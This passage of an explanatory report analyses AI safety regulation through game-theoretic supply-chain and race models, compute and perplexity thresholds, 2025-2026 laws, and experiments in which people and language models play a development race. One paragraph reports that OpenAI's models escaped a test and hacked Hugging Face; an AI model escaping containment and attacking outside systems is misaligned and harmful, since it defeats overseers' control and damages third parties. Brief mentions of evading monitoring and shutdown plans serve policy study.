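| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
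| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict safety floor for the specialist alone makes the product safer, but the developer supplies just enough safety to keep the specialist from quitting and takes all the profit. According to Laufer and colleagues, a floor for the developer alone never backfires, because the developer has already finished its part and the specialist cannot leave the work to it.

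The headline of Yildirim (2026), *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, is therefore broader than the result. In this model, a weak rule does harm only if it binds the specialist, leaves the developer room to withdraw, and is set just below the level of safety the companies would have reached without it.

### How general the result is

Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor for the specialist backfires not just in this example but however the companies split the revenue, provided that each gets a share and costs rise with the square of the work. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer's share is larger. The paper's formulas give a range of 0.45 to 0.50 if the developer gets 20% of the revenue, and about 0.30 to 0.50 if it gets 80%. A developer with a larger share does more safety work without a rule, so it saves more by stopping that work.

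In the full model, the companies also invest in performance, and work on one quality can change the cost of the other. Say that reaching performance a and safety b costs a² + b² + 2kab. Safety work then makes performance more expensive if k is positive and cheaper if k is negative. With revenue parameters of 1, Laufer and colleagues show that some floor backfires whenever k is below 1. Under this condition, both companies invest in safety even without a rule. Otherwise, safety would start at zero and no rule could lower it.

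Companies that foresee the problem might avoid it by agreeing on a different split of the revenue. Laufer and colleagues tested this by solving 49,686 games with different floors and revenue shares. They let the companies choose the split that gave the largest total earnings, the largest product of their earnings, or the most to whichever company earned less. Some floors backfired under all three ways of choosing the split.

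Bargaining can still reduce the damage. In the simple example with a floor of 0.40, the companies maximise their total earnings by cutting the developer's share to 40%. The developer then gains nothing by withdrawing, and safety stays at 0.50. Only floors between about 0.44 and 0.50 still backfire. At a floor of 0.49, which the paper works through, the companies earn the most by giving the developer 88% of the revenue and letting safety fall to 0.49. Bargaining to maximise total earnings removes the worst losses in this example, but it would do less if the companies had signed their contract before the rule came in.

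In the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, Laufer and colleagues caution that their results show what can happen and that their numbers do not measure any actual regulation. They therefore give a regulator a reason to check for this effect, but do not estimate how common or large it is.

### When rules for both companies pay for themselves

In the last row of the table, safety is twice as high as without a rule and both companies earn a third more. They don't reach this outcome on their own because each pays the full cost of its safety work but gets only half of the revenue that work brings in. If both did 0.50 of safety work, each would earn 0.25, but if one did only 0.25, it would earn 0.31 and its partner would earn 0.13. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to do more would not solve it, since the specialist moves last and would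 gain by breaking its word.

Safety floors for both companies make the promise binding. Laufer and colleagues prove that setting these floors slightly above the companies' unregulated safety levels increases safety and both companies' earnings in a wide range of cases. They exclude some cases in which safety and performance greatly reduce each other's costs, because the market may already encourage enough of both.

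If the companies in the example divide the work equally, they earn more than they would without a rule when the finished product's floor is between 0.50 and 1.50. Their earnings peak at 1.00, and both quit if the floor is above 2.00. These figures count only the companies' earnings, so harm to the public could justify a floor above 1.00.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that the prospect of such gains may explain why some companies call for regulation. In the table, however, the developer earns more when a strict floor binds only the specialist (0.41) than when floors bind both (0.25). A developer's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence that it wants rules for itself.

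### One developer with several customers

A general-purpose model usually serves many specialists, so a developer that cuts back affects all of their products. In the March 2025 version of Laufer and colleagues' paper, an example with three specialists shows that a floor of 1.2 for the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe and lowered total safety. Both of those products had been above 1.2 without the rule. In the June 2025 version's example, a floor for the specialists alone made all three products less safe. In both examples, a floor for the developer alone (0.8 in the March example) made every product slightly safer. Combining the two floors kept that gain and further improved the least safe product.

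The damage can also spread to products that no rule covers. Suppose the developer in the simple example supplies two specialists, one making medical software and the other a writing tool, and splits the revenue from each product equally with the specialist that makes it. Without a rule, the developer supplies 0.50, because its work now earns revenue from two products, and both products end up at 0.75. The next table shows what the model's payoffs imply if the regulator sets a floor only for the medical specialist.

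| Floor for the medical specialist | Floor for the developer | Safety of the medical software | Safety of the writing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | None | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | None | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The strict floor does what the regulator intended for the medical software but makes the writing tool less safe. This may be acceptable if the regulator has judged the risks correctly, since a less safe writing tool may do little harm. It is more worrying if the regulator has missed that the second product is also dangerous.

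A minimum safety standard for the developer solves the problem, but it is less precise than a rule for specialists, which can vary with the risk of each product. Unless the developer builds a separate model for each product, largely the same standard applies to the writing tool and the medical software.

### Which company should comply?

A common approach is to regulate whoever can most easily prevent the harm. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer for policymakers, advises that rules are likely to work better the more precisely they identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. But Laufer argues in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that looking for a single best-placed actor overlooks how a rule for one company changes what the others do. Laufer compares regulating only one company to making restaurants inspect every ingredient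 while requiring nothing of their suppliers, which might lead the suppliers to relax their own checks.

The model supports a compromise between these views. If safety work costs the specialist four times as much as it costs the developer, their total earnings are highest when the developer supplies 0.50 and the specialist adds 0.125. The company with the lower costs should do most of the work but not all of it, because each further improvement costs more than the last. Being best placed to prevent harm is therefore a reason to give a company a stricter duty, but not to exempt the others.

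The model may also understate the harm from a developer's withdrawal, because it treats the two companies' safety work as interchangeable. Fast Company Middle East gives the example of a medical software company that tests its product in clinics but cannot easily find weaknesses in the underlying model. If inspectors cannot find them either, a product could pass its safety test with serious flaws that the developer used to fix.

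The European Union's AI Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models and on companies that build applications, which avoids the most obvious gap. The rules could still backfire if the requirement for developers is very low, because developers would have room to cut back on safety. A legal threshold can also leave a gap by exempting some developers altogether.

### Partners and rivals

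These results do not apply directly to a race, because the developer and the specialist are partners, and each earns more when the other does more safety work. In the 2020 race model, a firm cannot use its rival's precautions to make its own product safer, and it benefits from them only because they slow the rival down. A safety floor for one competitor therefore improves the other's chance of winning the prize.

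Weak rules also fail differently in the two models. A weak penalty in a race only delays most firms, while a weak floor in the supply chain lets one company leave safety work to another. A stricter rule can solve either problem, but it does harm in a race's innovation zone. The supply-chain model has no such zone because its customers always pay more for a safer product.

Regulators still need to predict how companies outside a rule will respond. This is a reason to close gaps in coverage within a supply chain, but not to apply the same rule to every product. A regulator could exempt low-risk marketing tools and still require both the developer and the specialist to meet a standard for medical software.

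Real AI developers compete with one another as well as working with their customers, but Laufer and colleagues leave that competition to future work. Competition could weaken the backfire. In the simple example with a floor of 0.40, the specialist earns 0.04 if its developer withdraws but would earn 0.19 with one that still supplied 0.25, so it has a strong reason to switch. But if developers are also racing to release the most capable model, a rule that lets them leave safety work to their customers lets them save time as well as money.

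## What a regulator must know to target a rule

A regulator that wants to target a rule has to decide which races to leave alone, and will sometimes get it wrong. To do better than one rule for every race, it may need to be right only slightly more than half the time if setbacks hurt only the firms themselves, but almost every time if they also hurt outsiders. The main AI laws of late 2026 avoid the problem by sorting developers by things that are easier to check, such as the computing power they use or the revenue they earn. These are only loosely related to the risk in the race model.

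### How accurate the regulator has to be

Suppose half of all short races have a setback risk p of 0.1 and half have a risk of 0.6, with s = 1.5. Welfare is again 1 if every firm is SAFE and 1.5(1 − p) if every firm is UNSAFE, which is 1.35 in the low-risk races and 0.60 in the high-risk ones. With no rule, firms are UNSAFE in both kinds of race and welfare averages 0.975. Requiring firms to be SAFE in every race raises the average to 1, and requiring it only in the high-risk races raises the average to 1.175.

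Now suppose the regulator classifies each race correctly with probability a. A low-risk race then yields 1.35 with probability a and 1 otherwise. A high-risk race yields 1 with probability a and 0.60 otherwise. The average is

0.8 + 0.375a,

which is above 1 when a is more than 53%. A regulator that tossed a coin would get 0.9875, halfway between having no rule and having a uniform one.

This low figure holds only if setbacks do not harm outsiders. If each setback also causes outsiders a loss of h times a firm's share of the prize, SAFE conduct becomes better at a lower level of risk, as an earlier section showed, and the regulator's mistakes cause much larger losses.

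| Outside harm per setback (h) | No rule | Uniform rule | Perfect targeting | Accuracy needed to beat the uniform rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.975 | 1 | 1.175 | 53% |
| 1 | 0.450 | 1 | 1.100 | 87% |
| 2 | −0.075 | 1 | 1.025 | 98% |

At h = 2, even perfect targeting adds only 0.025, so it would not be worth doing if sorting the races took away more than that. When h is above about 2.3, SAFE conduct is better in the low-risk races too, so the rule no longer needs to be targeted.

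The 53% also depends on the even mix of races, which makes having no rule and having a uniform rule almost equally good. If only a fifth of races were high-risk and outsiders were safe, having no rule would average 1.20, and a regulator would need 78% accuracy to do better. If four fifths were high-risk, the regulator would need 82% accuracy to do better than the uniform rule. Targeting is easiest to justify when neither blanket policy is clearly better.

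### Which mistakes cost most

So far we have assumed that the regulator is equally likely to misjudge a low-risk race and a high-risk one, but it can choose to be more careful about one of these mistakes. At h = 1, exempting a low-risk race gains 0.2 and exempting a high-risk race loses 1.3. If the two types are equally common, exemptions produce a net gain when the regulator exempts more than 6.5 low-risk races for every high-risk one. The break-even ratio is 1.14 when outsiders are safe and 44 when h = 2.

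A cautious regulator might exempt only the races that look safest, say 30% of the low-risk races and, by mistake, 2% of the high-risk ones. The regulator would classify only 64% of races correctly, compared with 87% in the table, but average welfare would be 1.017, slightly higher than under the uniform rule. So a regulator needs much less knowledge to set a general requirement, with a narrow exemption for firms that show their projects are harmless, than to sort every race by risk.

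The regulator also needs to know the speed advantage, s. At a risk of 0.4, two UNSAFE firms get 0.9 if s is 1.5 and 1.2 if s is 2, so the rule helps in the first race and does harm in the second. The speed advantage may be harder to learn than the risk, because it depends on how much time a firm would save by skipping precautions, and the firm has no reason to tell the regulator.

### What economists say about uniform standards

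Most economic work on this question concerns standards that can be more or less strict, so an unsure regulator can choose an intermediate level. Kolstad (1987), in *Uniformity versus Differentiation in Regulating Externalities*, examines how much efficiency a regulator loses by setting a single standard when the ideal one varies. The loss depends on how steeply costs and benefits change as the standard moves away from its ideal level.

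Suppose the ideal strictness is 2 in one industry and 4 in another, and the loss is the square of any error. A single standard of 3 gives a loss of 1 in each industry. If the regulator sets standards of 2 and 4 but may confuse the industries, each mistake gives a loss of 4, so it needs to be right more than 75% of the time to beat the single standard. It can reduce the loss from mistakes by moving both standards closer to 3. With 70% accuracy, the best standards are 2.6 and 3.4, and the average loss is 0.84. If the regulator adjusts the standards to its accuracy in this way, any accuracy above 50% gives a lower average loss than the single standard.

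A regulator that is unsure will find it much harder to hedge with a weak penalty in a short race, because the penalty slows most firms down without making them SAFE.

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) studies a regulator that does not know how much harm each firm might do, although the firms do. The regulator can therefore only set one standard for all of them. Liability makes firms pay for the accidents they cause, so a more dangerous firm expects to pay more and takes more care, without the regulator having to identify it. This fails if the firm cannot afford to pay or nobody sues it. Shavell concludes that governments should often use both liability and regulation, with a lower standard than they would need without liability.

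Suppose the ideal level of care is 1 for half of firms and 3 for the other half, and that the social loss from any other level is half the square of its difference from the ideal. Suppose also that a quarter of the firms of each type would never have to pay for an accident, so liability does not lead them to take any care.

| Policy | Average loss to society |
|---|---|
| Liability only | 0.625 |
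| One standard of 2 | 0.500 |
| Liability and one standard of 1.4 | 0.200 |

With liability in place, the standard is needed mainly for firms that would escape payment. Among firms that would have to pay, the more dangerous ones voluntarily exceed the standard. In the race model, a uniform fine and a voluntary pledge use firms' private knowledge similarly. None of these works well against a catastrophe too large for any firm to pay for, so regulators must rely mainly on the standard in that case.

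### Learning the risk too late

Regulators usually know least about a technology when it is new. Han and colleagues cite the philosopher David Collingridge, who argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people cannot predict a technology's effects until it is in wide use, and that by then it is hard to control.

In the race model, with the same even mix of races, a regulator might learn each race's true risk only when firms have done half of the development work. It could leave all firms free until then and afterwards require SAFE conduct in the high-risk races, or it could require SAFE conduct everywhere from the start and release the low-risk races at that point. Either way, firms in the races whose rules change are UNSAFE for 40% of the rounds and run 40% of the usual setback risk.

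| Policy | Average welfare, no outside harm | Average welfare, h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE conduct in every race throughout | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Free at first, then bind high-risk races | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| Bind every race at first, then release low-risk ones | 1.08 | 1.05 |

Waiting works well if outsiders are safe, because much of the setback risk is still to come at the halfway point. If outsiders are at risk, the harm from early carelessness in dangerous races outweighs the benefit of leaving harmless races free. The temporary uniform rule does better than the permanent one in both columns, so it is a reasonable choice for a regulator that doesn't yet know how much harm outsiders face.

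A temporary rule requires that the regulator can learn about the risk while firms are being careful. For harms that appear only in use, which Gans emphasises, the regulator might never learn which races to release from the rule. Waiting to impose a rule also has a problem that the numbers don't include. Collingridge's point is that a government may no longer be able to impose one halfway through a race.

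### The case for one rule

Under a uniform rule, the regulator doesn't have to sort races, and firms know from the start what the rule requires. Firms also gain less by disguising what they do. Suppose a regulator would classify every race correctly if firms were honest, but some firms pass off dangerous projects as harmless. Targeting remains better than a uniform rule until 88% of the dangerous races escape in this way. The limit is 15% at h = 1 and about 2% at h = 2.

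Firms have a strong reason to seek exemptions. In a two-firm race at a risk of 0.6, each firm gets 1 if the rule binds both. If only one is exempt, it gets 1.2 and its rival gets nothing. Their average is then 0.6, the same as with no rule. A regulator therefore has to classify whole races rather than individual firms, which is difficult if it doesn't know who is competing with whom or if some competitors are abroad.

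Categories also attract lobbying. A company can lobby to move a boundary so that its own products fall on the favourable side, and few people outside the industry will notice. A uniform rule has no boundary between categories to move, but companies can still lobby to weaken it for everyone. If they succeed, the dangerous races lose protection along with the harmless ones. Even a uniform rule needs a definition of what counts as AI development.

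### How the laws sort AI developers

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to sorting by risk. It bans a few practices, places heavy duties on listed high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, requires some systems such as chatbots to identify themselves as AI, and leaves most other uses alone. A provider whose system falls under a listed use can still conclude that the system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This is cheaper than having officials examine every product, but it leaves part of the sorting to the companies that gain from an exemption.

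The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A provider can present evidence that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold on other grounds, such as how many people use them.

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in 2025 after the governor vetoed the broader Senate Bill 1047, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices affect other places. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to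 California's law, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

These state laws mostly require companies to disclose information rather than slow down, which weakens the case for narrow categories. Suppose a disclosure rule lowers welfare by 0.02 in each harmless race and raises it by 0.10 in each dangerous one. With an even mix, exempting all the harmless races and none of the dangerous ones would raise average welfare by only 0.01. Such a light rule can apply widely without much harm, unless the paperwork is far more expensive for small companies than for large ones.

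In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in California's AI safety law, SB 53. OpenAI had opposed the law, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then asked the state to strengthen it. One missed incident does not establish an error rate, but this was the kind of mistake that does the most harm in the race model.

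Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that California unveiled plans in November for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories. An updated federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would add a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself. This would sort developers by what they are doing, which is closer to the source of the danger than how much computing they use.

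### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

A computing threshold is easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will take before it starts. But the threshold becomes less accurate as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model as capable as one that takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train today would take only 10^26 in two years, which is California's threshold.

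In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that this total includes the training that follows a model's initial stage. A reply to the post points out that the largest models may still have exceeded 10^26 operations, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. Even so, a law that relied only on that threshold would have missed several of the most capable models in the world.

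According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also thinks that a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss capable models on its own, and that relying on it left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. It expects the lower threshold to affect its own models more than most competitors' because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

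David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the lower figure. In October, he warned that a bill drafted by Anthropic would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). In late November, he added that the threshold was about a hundred times below the 10^27 operations associated with leading models, and that its costs could give the best-funded laboratories an advantage over smaller ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Anthropic's disclosure a few days later undercuts the comparison with 10^27, at least for most of its own models. The disclosure does not address the complaint about smaller companies, which will reach 10^25 sooner as computing gets cheaper.

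The disagreement is partly about which mistakes matter more. Suppose, with invented figures, that the higher threshold covers 50% of the dangerous races and 5% of the harmless ones, while the lower threshold covers 90% of the dangerous races and 40% of the harmless ones. Suppose also that the rule makes every firm it covers SAFE, which is more than a disclosure law would do. Welfare in the even mix of races used above would be as follows.

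| Threshold | Average welfare, no outside harm | Average welfare, h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 1.066 | 0.770 |
| 10^25 | 1.085 | 0.995 |
| None (every race covered) | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The choice of threshold hardly matters if a setback doesn't harm outsiders. But if it harms them as much as it harms the firm, the lower threshold is far better, and covering everyone is slightly better still. So people who agree on how many harmless projects each threshold would cover can still disagree about where to set it if they disagree about the harm to outsiders.

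### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on a different measure, perplexity, along with other measurements. They would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower values. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

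Perplexity is attractive partly because it reflects better training methods as well as more computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one of several measures and quotes a commenter who prefers it to computing alone for this reason. It can also show sudden changes. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models and found that perplexity fell by about 2% a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 14% a year since.

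But perplexity describes a model only as it is after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks and can make it much more capable without improving its loss. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and its o3 model scored 149, although GPT-4.5 had the better loss. A limit on loss set between the two would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a similar comparison between o3 and GPT-4o, which had about the same loss but scored only 127. These gaps are large. Small ones would mean little, because the index scores come from tests run under different conditions.

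Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal but disputed that loss could serve as the limit by itself. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool with three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that companies held back in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, then advance faster once the limit rose.

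A developer could also manipulate the measurement. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, and less open to manipulation than a company's own argument that its model is safe. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not measure progress made outside pretraining.

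Anthropic would instead combine independent evaluators inside the laboratories with tests of what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models AI does. These measures track the danger more closely, but they require more judgement, so companies can dispute more. Even the best of them would measure capability, while setback risk in the race model depends on which precautions a developer skips and what happens when its product fails. Two equally capable AI models can therefore belong in different zones.

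### Audits, speed and the length of the race

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence distinguishes between companies only by whether they signed it. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the voluntary commitments consist of four layers of oversight and include internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by company boards, and the White House was considering making them legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

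Because the accord sets no speed limit, Gan expects the race to continue as before, but the audits could still help target a later rule. An auditor who sees which precautions a company takes, and how long they last, is well placed to estimate both the setback risk and the speed advantage. But a regulator would need to see those estimates, and companies may be less open with auditors if the findings can lead to stricter rules.

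None of these laws, limits and promises sorts races by how long they are likely to last. *We used game theory to determine which AI projects should be regulated* (The Next Web, 2022) advised regulators to work out the expected length of each race and apply different rules accordingly. Three of the researchers behind the race model wrote the article, which first appeared in The Conversation.

The length of a race can change whether a regulator should require safety. With a risk of 0.4, a speed advantage of 1.5 and no monitoring, all-UNSAFE yields 0.9 times as much as all-SAFE in the short race and 1.2 times as much in the long one. Requiring safety would therefore help the firms in the short race and hurt those in the long one.

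To use this, a regulator would have to estimate how much companies expect to gain from finishing first and how much from selling products along the way. AI developers pursue both, and they disagree about where the finish is. A high company valuation might reflect a large prize that investors expect soon, or steady sales over decades. But if each setback harms outsiders as much as it harms the firm, all-UNSAFE in this example yields only 0.3 times as much as all-SAFE in the short race and 0.4 times as much in the long one. A regulator with good reason to expect serious harm to outsiders can then require precautions without first working out how long the race will last.

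## Experiments with people and language models

In the race model, firms become more careful as the risk of a setback rises. But people who played the race for money chose UNSAFE as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%. Language models in the same game ranged from mostly careful to mostly careless. Neither experiment tested a safety rule, but the human results suggest that one could help most at high risk, where the 2020 model predicts that firms need none.

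### A race between strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of the rules. Each player ran a company in a single race against a randomly chosen stranger. In every round, each chose either SAFE, which moved them one step forward, or UNSAFE, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, on top of the payoffs from each round. A winner who had always chosen UNSAFE then lost everything with a probability of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Fewer UNSAFE choices lowered this risk in proportion.

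The researchers publicly registered their main predictions before collecting data, so they could not adjust the predictions to fit the results. They expected more SAFE choices at a risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected that people's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often they chose UNSAFE.

Comparing the 60% and 90% risk groups is a good test of the theory. If players could only be always SAFE or always UNSAFE, the even-mix test used for the 2020 model implies that SAFE should spread in this game above a risk of 0.66, which lies between the two groups. Yet players chose UNSAFE 55.8% of the time at 60% risk and 56.4% at 90%. The data are consistent with a drop of perhaps five percentage points, but not with the collapse in UNSAFE play that the theory predicts. The gambles did not predict players' choices either.

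However, the theory describes where a population ends up after a lot of copying, and each participant played only one race. The result shows how newcomers behave, but an industry may behave differently after many races have ended.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results, so this comparison was not preregistered. Players in that group chose UNSAFE 64.0% of the time, significantly more often than players in the other groups (p = 0.027 and p = 0.016). (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the table of averages and the regressions match the direction given here.) The difference may not be due to risk. The 10% group played later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The test also treats paired players as independent, although they influence each other. In a regression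 that accounts for both problems, neither higher-risk group differs significantly from the 10% group.

### What players responded to

When the planned tests found nothing, the researchers looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round onward. These exploratory results are better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

The rival's last choice was the strongest predictor of whether a player chose UNSAFE, with a coefficient of 0.83 in a simple regression that also included the player's first choice. With this coefficient, a player with a 45% chance of choosing UNSAFE after the rival chose SAFE would have a 65% chance after the rival chose UNSAFE. In the most detailed regression, the coefficient was 0.607 (p = 0.002) if the player had just chosen SAFE and about 1.0 if the player had just chosen UNSAFE.

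Random pairing makes it unlikely that careless people happened to be matched with each other. But a rival may be reacting to what the player did earlier, so the coefficient does not measure a one-way effect. The coefficient is also smaller, at 0.282 (p = 0.057) for a player who had just been SAFE, in a regression that allows some pairs to be more careless than others throughout. The researchers had preregistered this type of regression for testing the gambles. Players probably reacted to their rivals, but how strongly is uncertain.

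The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, suggests. The next table shows how one extra step of lead changed the log-odds of an UNSAFE choice, calculated by adding coefficients from the most detailed regression. A negative number means that players who were behind were more likely to choose UNSAFE.

| Choices in the previous round | Effect of one extra step of lead |
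|---|---|
| Both SAFE | −0.30 |
| Player SAFE, rival UNSAFE | −0.08 |
| Player UNSAFE, rival SAFE | +0.17 |
| Both UNSAFE | +0.21 |

Falling behind was therefore associated with more carelessness mainly when both players had just been careful. That result is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance when the regression leaves out the player's first choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just been UNSAFE, those in the lead were more likely to be UNSAFE again. This may be because habitually careless players tend to be in the lead.

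### A model fitted afterwards

Many players opened with UNSAFE and then followed their rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore built an evolutionary model that adds this strategy to the three in the 2020 model. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Humans Are More Diverse* that, when imitation is strong, the extended model predicts UNSAFE play 99% of the time at a risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%.

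The predicted collapse occurs because a player who loses safely can earn more on average than one who wins by taking risks. Against a rival who is always UNSAFE, a conditionally safe player stays half a step behind, never faces a setback and earns 16.6 points on average. The rival collects 118.4 points but, when the risk is 90%, keeps them only 10% of the time, for an average of 11.8. When the risk is 60%, the rival averages 47.4, which is more than the conditionally safe player earns.

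To match what people did, the researchers had to make imitation very weak (β = 0.01) and let players try a random strategy 5% of the time. At that strength, a player who sees someone else earning ten points more copies them with a probability of only 52.5%. The fitted model reproduces the broad pattern across the three groups, but a model with this much randomness can easily match three averages. It shows how retaliation could sustain carelessness, but it doesn't establish that people used these four strategies.

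### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, with copies of one model running both companies. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. People chose it 56% of the time, and the three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. The table shows how often people and five of the models chose UNSAFE at each level of risk. The human figures leave out the first round.

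| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models responded to risk in the direction the theory predicts, but much less sharply. Claude Opus 5 was UNSAFE in nearly every round at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. Its overall rate of 33% implies that it was hardly ever UNSAFE at 60% either. This is close to the pattern with the highest combined payoff for two players, since both being UNSAFE throughout gives a higher payoff than both being SAFE only when the risk is below 13%. A race between two copies of Claude Opus 5 would therefore hardly need a safety rule, though a race against a careless rival might.

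A model can match the human average without playing the way people do. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, all of which appeared among the human players. The two Claude models used almost only two of these patterns. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but about half of its games fitted none of the patterns.

The models also differed in what they reacted to. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict each player's next choice from five facts, such as the level of risk and who was ahead. The rival's last choice carried 48% of the weight in predicting people and 51% in predicting Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano it carried only 4%, and the gap between the players mattered most. People were hard to predict, and the algorithm's balanced accuracy for them was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

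In races with three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. The study ran no other models in these larger groups. Neither model's rate rises steadily with the number of companies, but this is a poor test of the theory that extra companies make a race more dangerous. There were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk. The companies also divided the same total income in every group, so five SAFE companies would each lose 0.2 a round.

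Small changes to the instructions could affect the models' play more than anything in the game. When the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, UNSAFE play rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured taste for risk was almost uncorrelated with UNSAFE play (−0.015). The models were following an instruction, so their response does not reveal their own taste for risk.

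Some models may not have understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of a race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. The larger models may do much better, but their choices alone don't show whether they were weighing the risk or following a habit.

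### Earlier evidence from tournaments

Economists studied risk-taking in contests long before the first laboratory experiments on AI races, and some of the most useful evidence comes from professionals competing for large rewards. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, followed 3,763 weightlifters at major championships from 1990 to 2006. Lifters must announce each weight before they attempt it, which reveals how much risk they intend to take. Those in sixth place announced 1.8 kilograms more than they would have in first place, a difference of about half the usual increase between attempts. Risk-taking declined further down the ranking. This fits the theory that competitors who are behind take more risk while they still have a chance of catching up.

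Becker and Huselid (1992) found in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems* that the gap between prizes in motor racing affected both drivers' performance and their safety. A government could therefore consider changing the prize in a technology race as well as regulating conduct.

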